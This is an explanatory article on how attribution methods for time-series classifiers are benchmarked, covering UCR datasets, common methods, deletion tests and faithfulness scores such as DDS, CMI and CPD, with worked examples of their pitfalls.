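# Benchmarking attribution methods for time-series classifiers: evaluation protocols, faithfulness tests and their pitfalls

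## What attribution benchmarks compare

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the sound of an engine. A time-series classifier is a model that assigns each series to one of a fixed set of classes. An attribution method scores every time step in a series for its influence on a given prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods often give high scores to different time steps for the same prediction. Researchers use benchmarks to try to establish which scores to trust.

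### The classification task

Many of these benchmarks include FordA, a dataset in which each series holds 500 measurements of engine noise. The classifier has to decide whether a certain symptom is present in a part of the car. *Self-supervised Contrastive Representation Learning for Semi-supervised Time-Series Classification* (2022) traces the data to a competition at a 2008 computing congress, which also produced a noisier companion set, FordB. The classifier outputs a pair of probabilities, say 0.97 for "symptom present" and 0.03 for "absent". These probabilities don't show which of the 500 measurements mattered. An attribution method assigns a number to each time step, and software usually draws these 500 numbers as a heatmap behind the curve.

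FordA belongs to the UCR archive, a public collection that Eamonn Keogh's laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth to 128. Before the archive, most papers used a single artificial dataset made for that paper, so rival approaches were almost impossible to compare. Each dataset in the archive has a fixed split into training and test series so that other teams can reproduce results exactly. Most of the series are also z-normalised, meaning that the archivists subtracted each series' mean and divided by its standard deviation. Zero therefore represents the series' average level rather than no signal, which affects several attribution methods described below.

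Benchmarks repeatedly use a handful of the archive's larger datasets. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two standard classifiers on four of them for *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, the source of the figures below.

| Dataset | What the classifier distinguishes | Training / test series | Time steps | Classes | Test accuracy, ResNet / InceptionTime |
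|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Engine symptom present or absent | 3,601 / 1,320 | 500 | 2 | 93.7% / 95.2% |
| FordB | The same, in noisy conditions | 3,636 / 810 | 500 | 2 | 80.4% / 84.9% |
| Wafer | Normal or abnormal processing of a silicon wafer | 1,000 / 6,164 | 152 | 2 | 99.3% / 99.8% |
| ElectricDevices | Type of household device, from its electricity use | 8,926 / 7,711 | 96 | 7 | 71.6% / 70.2% |

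In Wafer, only about one series in nine is abnormal. Two sets of fetal heart recordings, NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1 and 2, also recur. The selection has changed little over the years. *GRAIL* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, still uses FordA and Wafer alongside synthetic data and heart recordings.

Most of the classifiers in these benchmarks are one of four types of neural network. A ResNet stacks many layers of short learned filters, which slide along the series and each respond to a local shape. Shortcut connections carry the input of each block of layers past the block, which makes deep stacks trainable. InceptionTime applies filters of several lengths side by side, so that one layer can detect both short and long shapes. Both are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). An LSTM reads the series one step at a time and updates an internal memory, using learned gates to control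 what the memory keeps. A transformer compares all the time steps with one another and combines their information using weights computed separately for each series.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

Here $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ is the series and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the class it predicted. *Gradient saliency* takes the derivative of $f$ with respect to each $x_i$, usually ignoring the sign. A time step scores highly if a tiny change in its value would change $f(x)$ a lot. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in one pass, so the method needs little computation. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) observed that derivatives identify the changes that would make an image look more or less like a car to the network, not which parts of the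 image are evidence for a car.

*Integrated Gradients* measures contributions against a baseline $x'$, a reference series that is supposed to carry no information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real series, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each value has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

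The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the output for the baseline.

*Feature ablation*, or *occlusion*, needs no derivatives. It replaces one time step, or a window $W$ of neighbouring steps, with baseline values and records how far the output falls:

$$r_W = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus W},\, x'_W),$$

where the second term is the output for a series that differs from the original only inside the window.

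Both of these formulas require a choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the population mean, a random training sample and a blurred copy of the input among the common options, and many implementations use zeros. A time step whose value equals its baseline gets a score of zero from Integrated Gradients, and also from occlusion if the window covers only that step. In a z-normalised series with a zero baseline, a step at the average level therefore scores zero, even if the classifier depends on the engine being quiet at that moment.

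*DeepLIFT* also needs a reference input. It runs the network on the original series and the reference, compares each neuron's activations in the two runs, and passes the differences back layer by layer to the time steps. Sarpong and Commey note that, under one version of its rules, the result approaches Integrated Gradients as the increments in the input become small. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older, related method, starts from the output score itself and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer, keeping the total the same.

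*GradCAM* works only on CNNs and uses no baseline. It weights each feature map from the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. It keeps the positive part of the sum and stretches it to the length of the series. Its heatmaps tend to be smooth and coarse because they come from a late layer.

*LIME* treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the series, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. *SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are time steps and the payout is the prediction. A step's score is the average change in the output when that step is added to the ones before it, taken over every possible order of adding the steps.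 A series of 500 steps has $2^{500}$ possible groups, so practical versions approximate the score. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to sampled groups, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients over randomly drawn baselines. Since a network cannot run on a series with missing steps, every version must fill in some value for them.

All of these came to time series from images, text or tabular data. Some newer methods take time into account, including two that *CoLaX* (2026) uses for comparison. WinIT removes whole intervals and models dependence between steps, while ShapeX cuts the series into characteristic segments and computes a Shapley value for each.

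### Different scores for the same prediction

Attribution methods can give different results for the same prediction even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a fault produces two pulses of heights $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a toy classifier outputs $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, so either pulse at height 1 is enough for the full score. For a series that contains both, $x = (1, 1)$, the gradient is zero for each pulse because the output has already reached its maximum. Occlusion with a zero baseline also gives each pulse zero, because removing either one leaves the output at 1. Integrated Gradients, from the same baseline, gives each pulse 0.5, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Exact Shapley values are also 0.5 each. The results differ because the methods measure different things about redundant evidence.

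Attribution methods also disagree on real classifiers. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, applied four methods to one transformer's diagnosis from a patient's electrocardiogram and got four very different maps. Three of the methods approximate Shapley values, so methods that share a theory can still disagree. Baer and colleagues show a FordB series on which plain gradients and Gradient SHAP highlight different stretches for the same InceptionTime prediction. These are single examples, but Sarpong and Commey report a broader comparison from outside time series, in which Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based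 xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports that even a single method can give different explanations when the user changes its settings.

Choosing the heatmap that looks most sensible is a poor way to compare attribution methods, because what looks sensible depends on the viewer's expectations. Turbé and colleagues object that this procedure assumes the network uses the same features as a human expert, which nothing in training forces it to do. Samek and colleagues point out that a handwritten "3" differs from an "8" partly because it lacks the strokes on the left, so a good heatmap may highlight an empty area. An attractive map can even have little to do with the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites work showing that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and that others react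 to changes in the input that have no effect on the model.

Time series make inspection even harder. Most people can find the dog in a photograph, but Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* that raw series are long and even domain experts struggle to read them. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) add in *From Confusion to Clarity* that people may not judge explanation quality consistently, and that what counts as accurate varies with the task.

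Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that "which explanation is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question, since each method defines importance differently. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy every item on a short list of reasonable requirements. A benchmark can still test something definite, such as whether the prediction falls when the top-scoring time steps are removed, but its ranking applies only to that test. Even this test is hard to interpret when evidence is redundant. On the toy classifier, removing one pulse has no effect on the prediction, and the entire drop comes when the second is removed too.

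### Faithful, accurate or useful

People may mean any of three things when they call an explanation good. One is *faithfulness*, also called fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, consider faithfulness the first requirement an attribution method should meet. Most of the benchmarks for time series test it.

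Another question is whether the high scores fall on the pattern that distinguishes the classes. Researchers can check this directly with synthetic data because they put the pattern there themselves. But a classifier may need only part of the pattern, or may use something outside it, and Šimić and colleagues argue that researchers should not fault an attribution method for correctly reporting this.

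The last is whether the explanation helps a person. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) draws on a scheme with five groups of measures. Four cover people's mental model of the system, their satisfaction with the explanation, their trust, and how well they perform a task together with the machine. The fifth is purely computational and includes deletion tests.

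A high faithfulness score does not show whether an attribution marks the features that really distinguish the classes, or whether it helps the person using it. Suppose an engine classifier has learned to recognise a click made by the recording equipment, because the faulty engines happened to go through one particular test bench. An attribution method that marks the click is faithful to the classifier but misses the fault. Its heatmap may be very useful to an engineer about to install the classifier in a factory, because it reveals the classifier's reliance on the click, but it would not help a mechanic find the broken part.

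### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark begins with a choice of datasets. In one of the largest studies on time series, Šimić and colleagues used five from the UCR archive: FordA, FordB, Wafer and the two fetal heart sets. They chose datasets with many training series, to limit overfitting, and on which high accuracy was possible. Those are sound reasons, but five datasets out of 128 is a small sample, and Dau and colleagues have shown how misleading a selection can be. They invented a deliberately silly way to compare series, which discards the first quarter of each, and listed 20 datasets on which it beat the ordinary distance measure. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19, counting only gains of at least one percentage point, and drew or lost on 66.

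A benchmark also needs accurate trained models, because an attribution method can only reflect what a classifier has learned. Samek and colleagues note that a random classifier will yield random heatmaps. Šimić and colleagues aimed for at least 93% accuracy on FordA and 99% on Wafer. They tried five architectures: a ResNet, an Inception network, an LSTM, a transformer adapted from computer vision, and a plain multilayer network. For each pairing of architecture and dataset, they trained 30 copies from different random starting points and kept five for the experiments, so that results would not depend on the peculiarities of one network.

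Attribution benchmarks compare attribution methods. Šimić and colleagues tested eleven, plus a control that assigns random scores. They took most of the code from Captum, a public software library, and used its default settings. They therefore compared particular versions of the methods, including their default baselines, and a different baseline could make Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT perform better or worse.

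The benchmark then tests the attributions. For faithfulness, it usually uses a deletion test, which replaces parts of the series in order of their attributed importance and records how the predicted probability changes. The experimenter has to choose the replacement values and how many neighbouring steps to replace at once. Occlusion computes its attributions by a very similar operation, one window at a time, so this kind of test gives it an advantage over gradient-based methods. The benchmark reduces the results of each test to a single score and ranks the methods by their scores, first for one dataset and model and then across all of them.

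Šimić and colleagues combined five architectures, five trained copies of each, twelve sets of attributions, 23 replacement methods, two region sizes and two deletion orders, and put the total at 27,600 runs for every test series. The correct count is slightly lower, at 24,840, because two of the attribution methods, GradCAM and a variant of it, run only on the two convolutional architectures.

### Where deletion tests came from

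Before the deletion test was used on time series, Samek and colleagues introduced its general form for image classifiers in 2015, extending an earlier procedure that flipped single black-and-white pixels. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attributed relevance, and overwrote them with random values, starting with the most relevant, an order they called "most relevant first", or MoRF. Overwriting 100 squares replaced 15.7% of the image. They averaged the fall in the classifier's score over 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared it with the fall from overwriting squares in random order.

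LRP outperformed gradient saliency and a third method on all three collections. Several of the researchers had also invented LRP, and they argued that the test does not depend on the principle behind LRP. On one collection, gradient saliency did worse than the random control.

Schlegel and colleagues brought the idea to time series in 2019, using nine UCR datasets and one heartbeat dataset. They trained a small CNN and an LSTM on each dataset and added ResNet-based models where earlier work supplied a design. For every test series they computed attributions with saliency, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP, and selected the time steps whose attribution exceeded a threshold such as the 90th percentile. They then altered the series in one of four ways: setting those steps to zero, inverting them (subtracting each value from the maximum), reversing the order of a short stretch that began there, or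 replacing every value in that stretch with its mean. They ran the classifier again and measured how much accuracy fell. If the attributions were right, altering the selected steps should reduce accuracy more than altering the same number of random ones.

Zeroing values on the CNN produced the expected gap for some methods. The average normalised loss was 0.48 for DeepLIFT and 0.44 for LRP, against 0.17 for random steps and 0.16 for LIME. The best methods differed between networks, and on the LSTM, perturbing the steps DeepLIFT picked caused no loss. Schlegel and colleagues, who called the results preliminary, concluded that SHAP was the most robust across models. In the same table, inverting values on the CNN instead of zeroing them gave a loss of 0.45 for both random steps and the steps DeepLIFT picked, so the test could no longer distinguish DeepLIFT from chance.

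## How a deletion test works and how it is scored

Schlegel and colleagues altered all the selected time steps at once and reran the classifier once. Later benchmarks often replace the series piece by piece and record the prediction each time, which gives a curve instead of a single value. This takes far more computing, but Šimić and colleagues think it is worthwhile because a single value misses fluctuations along the way that can indicate unsuitable replacement values or a wrong ranking.

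### The procedure

The test starts with a trained classifier, one series from the test set, and the scores that an attribution method gave to that series' time steps for the predicted class. The version that Šimić and colleagues use then runs as follows.

1. Cut the series into regions of equal length. A region size of 2.5% gives 40 regions, each covering 12 or 13 of the 500 steps in a FordA series.
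2. Average the attributions inside each region and rank the regions by their averages.
3. Replace the values in the top-ranked region, run the classifier on the altered series, and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Leave that region altered, replace the next one down the ranking, and record the probability again. This is the MoRF order, most relevant first.
5. Stop when half of the series has new values, which takes 20 deletions.
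6. Return to the original series and repeat the process from the bottom of the ranking upwards, again stopping at half. This is the LeRF order, least relevant first.

"Deletion" is a loose word for this, since every deleted value gets a substitute, and the choice of substitute can decide the outcome.

The averaging in step 2 also affects the result. A region with one score of 12 and eleven zeros has an average of 1, so it ranks below a region that scores 2 throughout, even if the time step that scored 12 is the most important in the series. Positive and negative scores in the same region also partly cancel. For series with several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer, Šimić and colleagues cut each channel into regions separately and then rank all the regions together.

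Each run stops halfway, so together the two runs replace every region exactly once. If both continued to the end, their curves would meet, because each would finish on a series made entirely of replacement values. Baer and colleagues define the test for any number of deletions, up to the whole series, so two studies with different stopping points can report different scores for the same attributions.

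At a region size of 2.5%, each series needs 40 runs of the classifier. FordA's 1,320 test series therefore need 52,800 runs for one classifier, one attribution method and one replacement method. Testing all twelve sets of attributions with all 23 replacement methods takes about 14.6 million runs for a single ResNet. Regions of 10% cut the number of runs to a quarter, but they test a ranking of only ten regions instead of 40.

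A catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists many variants of the deletion test. Some remove a fixed share of the input at once. Others count how many deletions it takes to change the predicted class, or start with a blank input and insert values. Filling in the ten most relevant regions of a blank series gives the same input as deleting all the other regions from the original in LeRF order, so the MoRF insertion curve is the LeRF deletion curve read from right to left. According to the catalogue, MoRF deletion tests whether the highlighted values are necessary for the prediction, while LeRF deletion tests whether they are sufficient.

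### What the MoRF curve hides

The commonest score uses only the MoRF curve. Let $M_k$ be the predicted class's probability after $k$ deletions in MoRF order, out of $m$ deletions in all. Up to a scaling factor, the area under the curve is the average reading:

$$A_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} M_k .$$

A small area is supposed to be a good result because it means the predicted probability dropped sharply early on. Suppose the probability starts at 1 and is 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 after four successive deletions. The area is 0.325. If a second test on the same series gives 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, the area is 0.0125, which looks far better.

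In *Perturbation Effect*, Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) argued that this score is misleading for time series because it leaves out the features with low relevance. They set out four faults in their 2025 study.

The area can hide a bad replacement method. Šimić and colleagues show two tests of the same explanation of the same prediction that differ only in the replacement values. In one test, the probability drops to 0 almost immediately on the MoRF curve, which looks excellent, but it drops to 0 almost as fast on the LeRF curve. The new values were so unlike anything in the training data that the classifier's prediction changed whichever region they replaced.

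The area is also hard to interpret without a control. Random attributions also produce a declining MoRF curve, sometimes at a plausible rate, because replacing enough of any series eventually damages the prediction. An area of 0.4 might therefore be good or poor, and the experimenter has to rerun the test with random scores to find out.

A reversed ranking also goes unnoticed. If an attribution method systematically gives its lowest scores to the most important steps, the MoRF curve falls slowly and the method looks worse than random, even though it has found the important steps. Šimić and colleagues consider this worth detecting because a user can correct the explanations by reversing the ranking.

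Their remaining objection is to averaging over a test set. A method with an area of 0.4 on every series has the same mean as one with 0.05 on half of them and 0.75 on the rest. The second method might work for one class and fail for the other, which would matter a great deal if the failures were all on the abnormal wafers.

### The gap between two curves

Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, proposed a score for image classifiers that uses both curves. They took up an argument by Ancona and colleagues that a MoRF curve can fall for the wrong reason. Neural networks are sensitive to slight changes in their input, so a patch of an image need not contain anything meaningful for its removal to disrupt the output. An attribution method can do well in the MoRF order by finding such fragile spots. It does well in the LeRF order only if the parts it ranks highest are enough for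 the classification. With $L_k$ as the probability after $k$ LeRF deletions, the degradation score (DS) is the average gap:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (L_k - M_k).$$

DS runs from -1 to 1. For the first test above, suppose the LeRF values are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7. The gaps are then 0.35, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.5, and DS is 0.525. If the LeRF values for the second test are 0.06, 0, 0 and 0, its DS is only 0.0025. In that test, deleting the region ranked least important did almost as much damage as deleting the one ranked most important, so the attribution was much worse than the nearly perfect MoRF curve alone suggested.

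DS therefore exposes a replacement method that ruins every prediction. It also has a fixed baseline of zero for random attributions, because MoRF and LeRF are then both random orders and neither curve should lie above the other on average. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, random attributions scored 0.000 for both networks and both patch sizes. A reversed ranking puts the LeRF curve below the MoRF curve and makes the score negative.

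The second test shows that a score near zero may be caused by the replacement method rather than the attribution method. Šimić and colleagues write that an attribution method whose score is very close to zero should be avoided, but to tell the two causes apart, the experimenter has to try several attribution methods with the same replacement method. If all of them score zero, the replacement values are the more likely cause.

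Subtraction also combines two properties into one score, although an attribution method can have one without the other. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that the MoRF and LeRF orders can legitimately rank attribution methods differently when the highlighted and unhighlighted parts of an input share information. For example, the toy classifier gives the full score if either of two pulses is present. Suppose the pulses are in a series of eight regions and each run deletes four. An attribution method that ranks both pulses at the top gets a MoRF curve of 1, 0, 0, 0 and a LeRF curve that stays at 1, so its DS is 0.75. Another method ranks one pulse first and the other last. Each run then leaves one pulse in place, so both curves stay at 1 and DS is zero. Both methods have perfect LeRF curves because their top-ranked evidence is sufficient for the full score.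 The second method's DS of zero is due entirely to its MoRF curve, and random attributions would also get zero on average.

Researchers can also tune a method on the same score they use to evaluate it. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their own attribution method that gave the highest degradation score, but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. On one of the two networks, with the larger patches, their best version scored 0.585, against 0.576 for Guided GradCAM, the best of the other methods. On the other network, it scored 0.573, against 0.577 for Guided GradCAM. Because they tuned only their own method, differences this small are weak evidence that one method is more faithful.

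### Giving early deletions more weight

DS treats every deletion alike. A gap that opens at the first deletion counts for no more than one that opens at the last, although an early gap is better evidence that the method put the right regions at the two ends of its ranking. Šimić and colleagues therefore use the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), which multiplies each gap by a weight that shrinks with the cube of the remaining steps:

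$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} (L_k - M_k)\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{3}, \qquad n = m+1 .$$

The number $n$ is one more than the number of deletions because the original series, where both curves have the same value, counts as a step. The first test then works out like this:

| Deletions | MoRF | LeRF | Gap | Weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.512 | 0.1792 |
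| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.1296 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.064 | 0.0416 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.0040 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.354. To put the score on a scale from -1 to 1, Šimić and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value, the sum of the weights after the starting point. Here that sum is 0.8, so the normalised DDS is 0.443. The second test scores 0.006.

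With cubic weights, the first five deletions in a test of 20 carry 67% of the total weight and the last ten carry 7%. A normalised DDS of 1 requires the first MoRF deletion to take the probability from 1 to 0 and the LeRF deletions to have no effect. Šimić and colleagues note that this is rare, because most predictions depend on more than one feature.

As a result, a low DDS doesn't necessarily mean a poor attribution. Suppose a classifier relies equally on five of the 40 regions, so that deleting each one lowers its probability by 0.2, and deleting any of the other 35 has no effect. An attribution method that ranks the regions perfectly gets a normalised DDS of 0.69. If the classifier relies on ten regions and each deletion lowers the probability by 0.1, a perfect ranking gets 0.44. Redundant evidence lowers the score further. In the toy example, the method that found both pulses had a DS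 of 0.75, but its DDS is 0.36 because the first deletion, which is heavily weighted, doesn't change the probability. DDS values are useful for comparing attribution methods on one classifier and one dataset, but a difference between datasets may reflect only how widely each classifier's reliance is spread across regions.

### Consistency and the combined index

None of these averages reveals whether a method works on most series or only on some. The Perturbation Effect Size (PES) is a simple count for this purpose. It is the share of series with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative DDS:

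$$\mathrm{PES} = \frac{\#(\mathrm{DDS}>0) - \#(\mathrm{DDS}<0)}{\#\,\text{series}} .$$

If 80 of 100 series have a positive score and 20 a negative one, PES is 0.6. The original 2022 version compared the plain areas under the two curves. Šimić and colleagues switched to DDS in 2025 so that early gaps would count for more in PES too.

PES ignores the size of the gap. The second test above, with its DDS of 0.006, counts as a full success. A replacement method that barely alters the series can produce tiny positive scores almost everywhere, and a PES close to 1, without showing much about the attributions. Šimić and colleagues therefore combine the count with the mean DDS in the Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI), using the harmonic mean:

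$$\mathrm{CMI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{|\mathrm{DDS}|^{-1} + |\mathrm{PES}|^{-1}} & \text{if } \mathrm{DDS}\cdot\mathrm{PES} \ge 0,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CMI combines the mean DDS and PES as a harmonic mean, so it is zero if either is zero. A harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of its two parts, so a high PES can't make up for a tiny DDS. CMI is 0.51 when the mean DDS is 0.443 and PES is 0.6, but only 0.013 when the mean DDS is 0.006 and PES is a perfect 1.

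CMI also helps with the ambiguity of a zero score. For each replacement method, Šimić and colleagues record CMI_max, the highest CMI reached by any attribution method they tested. If CMI_max is close to zero, they conclude that the replacement method does not suit the classifier and the dataset, and they give its results little weight.

The formula takes absolute values because a harmonic mean makes no sense for negative numbers, but this brings back one of the original problems, since CMI cannot distinguish a correct ranking from a reversed one. A method with a mean DDS of -0.443 and a PES of -0.6 gets a CMI of 0.51, the same as a method with 0.443 and 0.6. Šimić and colleagues defend this because the first method can still tell relevant from irrelevant features. That is true, but anyone who chooses such a method by its CMI will see heatmaps with the highest scores on the time steps that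 matter least. The signs of DDS and PES show the reversal, so a benchmark that ranks by CMI needs to publish them as well.

CMI doesn't separate the classes either. Baer and colleagues' class-adjusted score is the plain DS minus a penalty for differences between classes.

### A check on an untrained network

Šimić and colleagues tested CMI by comparing a trained and an untrained ResNet on FordA, with regions of 2.5%. They reasoned that explanations of an untrained model should be mostly noise, so its CMI should stay near zero whatever the attribution or replacement method. With padding, which fills a region with the last value before it, CMI_max was 0.4507 for the trained network and 0.0008 for the untrained one. Across all the replacement methods, the untrained network's CMI_max never exceeded 0.0059.

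The last two columns show individual scores for an extreme replacement, a negative value 100 times the largest magnitude in the series. This replacement gave the untrained network its highest score.

| Attribution method | Trained, padding | Untrained, padding | Trained, extreme value | Untrained, extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.4507 | 0.0004 | 0.0 | 0.0059 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.3355 | 0.0008 | 0.0 | 0.0048 |
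| GradCAM | 0.3114 | 0.0007 | 0.0 | 0.0059 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2221 | 0.0008 | 0.0 | 0.0047 |
| Saliency | 0.1111 | 0.0001 | 0.0 | 0.0002 |
| Random scores | 0.0093 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0001 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0047 | 0.0001 | 0.0 | 0.0001 |
| LIME | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0003 |

When the extreme value is used as the replacement, every attribution method scores zero on the trained network, including feature ablation, which scores 0.45 with padding. A zero can therefore come from the replacement method alone. The random control shows roughly how large a score chance can produce, and KernelSHAP and LIME score below the control on this network.

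The check is weaker evidence for CMI than it first appears. An untrained network still computes a definite function of its input, and an attribution method can describe that function correctly. In the last column, feature ablation, GradCAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are well ahead of random scores, as they are on the trained network, which doesn't look like pure noise. The CMI values are more likely tiny because the untrained network's probabilities hardly move, which keeps DDS and therefore CMI small. The check shows that CMI doesn't indicate strong separation when predictions barely respond to deletion, but it can't show that CMI ranks attribution methods correctly when predictions do respond.

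### When contributions cancel

Some time steps count against the predicted class. In a patient's record, a high lactate reading may push a classifier towards predicting death while a steady blood pressure pushes it the other way. Integrated Gradients and several other methods give the two readings opposite signs, but many newer methods for time series report only the size of each influence.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that common tests are unfair to signed methods. These tests remove the $K$ values with the highest attributions all at once and measure the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.6. Deleting step A, which supports the prediction, lowers it to 0.3, and then deleting step B, which opposes the prediction, raises it back to 0.6. A method that correctly ranks A and B as the two most influential steps gets no credit, because deleting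 them together leaves the probability unchanged. A method that instead picks two minor supporting steps, each of which contributes 0.05, scores higher because deleting them lowers the probability by 0.1.

Their remedy is to delete the values one at a time and add up the changes whatever their direction. For the Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), they remove the values with the largest absolute attributions first:

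$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series after $k$ deletions, $F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes, and the double bars add up the absolute changes across them. With two classes, every change counts twice, since one probability gains what the other loses. Steps A and B give a CPD of 1.2, and the two minor steps give 0.2. The companion measure, Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP), uses the same sum but removes the values with the smallest absolute attributions first:

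$$\mathrm{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

A faithful method should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

Jang and colleagues' main experiment used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. The classifier, a small recurrent network similar to an LSTM, uses 48 hourly readings of 32 measurements to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They compared 13 existing attribution methods with their own, also called TIMING, and deleted values by setting them to zero. TIMING is a version of Integrated Gradients that keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their real values along the path from the baseline, so that the intermediate series look less artificial. Extrmask and ContraLSP, in the table below, are recent methods that learn which values to mask.

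| Attribution method | Predictions unchanged after masking 20% at once (lower is better) | CPD, 50 deletions (higher is better) | CPD, 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 | 0.281 |
| Feature occlusion | 99.1% | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| Gradient SHAP | 97.5% | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 | 0.469 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 | 0.505 |

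ContraLSP is the best method by the older measure and the worst by CPD. Extrmask and ContraLSP also led on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two other measures that change many values at once. Jang and colleagues explain that these methods tend to give opposing evidence zero importance, so their top-ranked values all push the prediction in one direction and their effects don't cancel out. The CPP curves support this explanation, since deleting the values that these methods ranked as unimportant changed the predictions considerably.

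In a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of sign, Jang and colleagues ranked the same Integrated Gradients scores by absolute size and by signed value. After they masked 10% of the values, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same with the absolute ranking and 85.5% with the signed one, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask. A lower percentage is better on this test, so keeping the signs moved Integrated Gradients, the older method, from well behind Extrmask to well ahead of it. On CPD, however, the absolute ranking scored better, with 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed one.

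TIMING's lead over ordinary Integrated Gradients is less certain. On MIMIC-III, the gap of 0.024 is close to each score's standard error of 0.021 over five repetitions. On five other datasets, with 10% of the values deleted, the gains ranged from 1.0% on power readings from household freezers to 109.8% on simulated boiler data. On Wafer, CPD increased from 0.500 to 0.674, far more than the standard errors of about 0.015. On the freezer data, the increase from 0.405 to 0.409 is much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.11, so it shows no real difference.

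Feature occlusion scores almost nothing, even though its similarity to the deletion test should give it an advantage. One possible reason is that the replacement values differed. The test used zeros, while Jang and colleagues describe occlusion as using either zeros or random noise.

CPD also has weaknesses. If the probability never rises, its changes add up to the total fall, so CPD doesn't depend on when the fall happens. With two classes, the first test above has a CPD of 1.6, and it would have the same CPD if the probability stayed at 1 for three deletions and dropped to 0.2 at the fourth. The second test, in which the replacement values ruined every prediction, has a CPD of 2.0, so it scores better than the first on CPD alone, as it does on the area under the MoRF curve. Its CPP is also 2.0, which reveals the problem and is a good reason to report both metrics.

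Fluctuations are harder to interpret. Šimić and colleagues treat a curve that jumps up and down as a possible symptom of bad replacement values or a bad ranking, whereas every jump raises CPD. Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method could inflate its score by alternating between supporting and opposing values. They ask users not to do this, but the formula doesn't prevent it. Suppose a two-class prediction starts at a probability of 0.5, and four steps have equal influence, two in each direction. Deleting a supporting step lowers the log-odds by 2, and deleting an opposing step raises them by 2. Alternating gives a CPD of 3.05. Deleting both supporting steps first gives 1.93 for the same four steps, because the second deletion comes when the probability is already low and has little room to fall.

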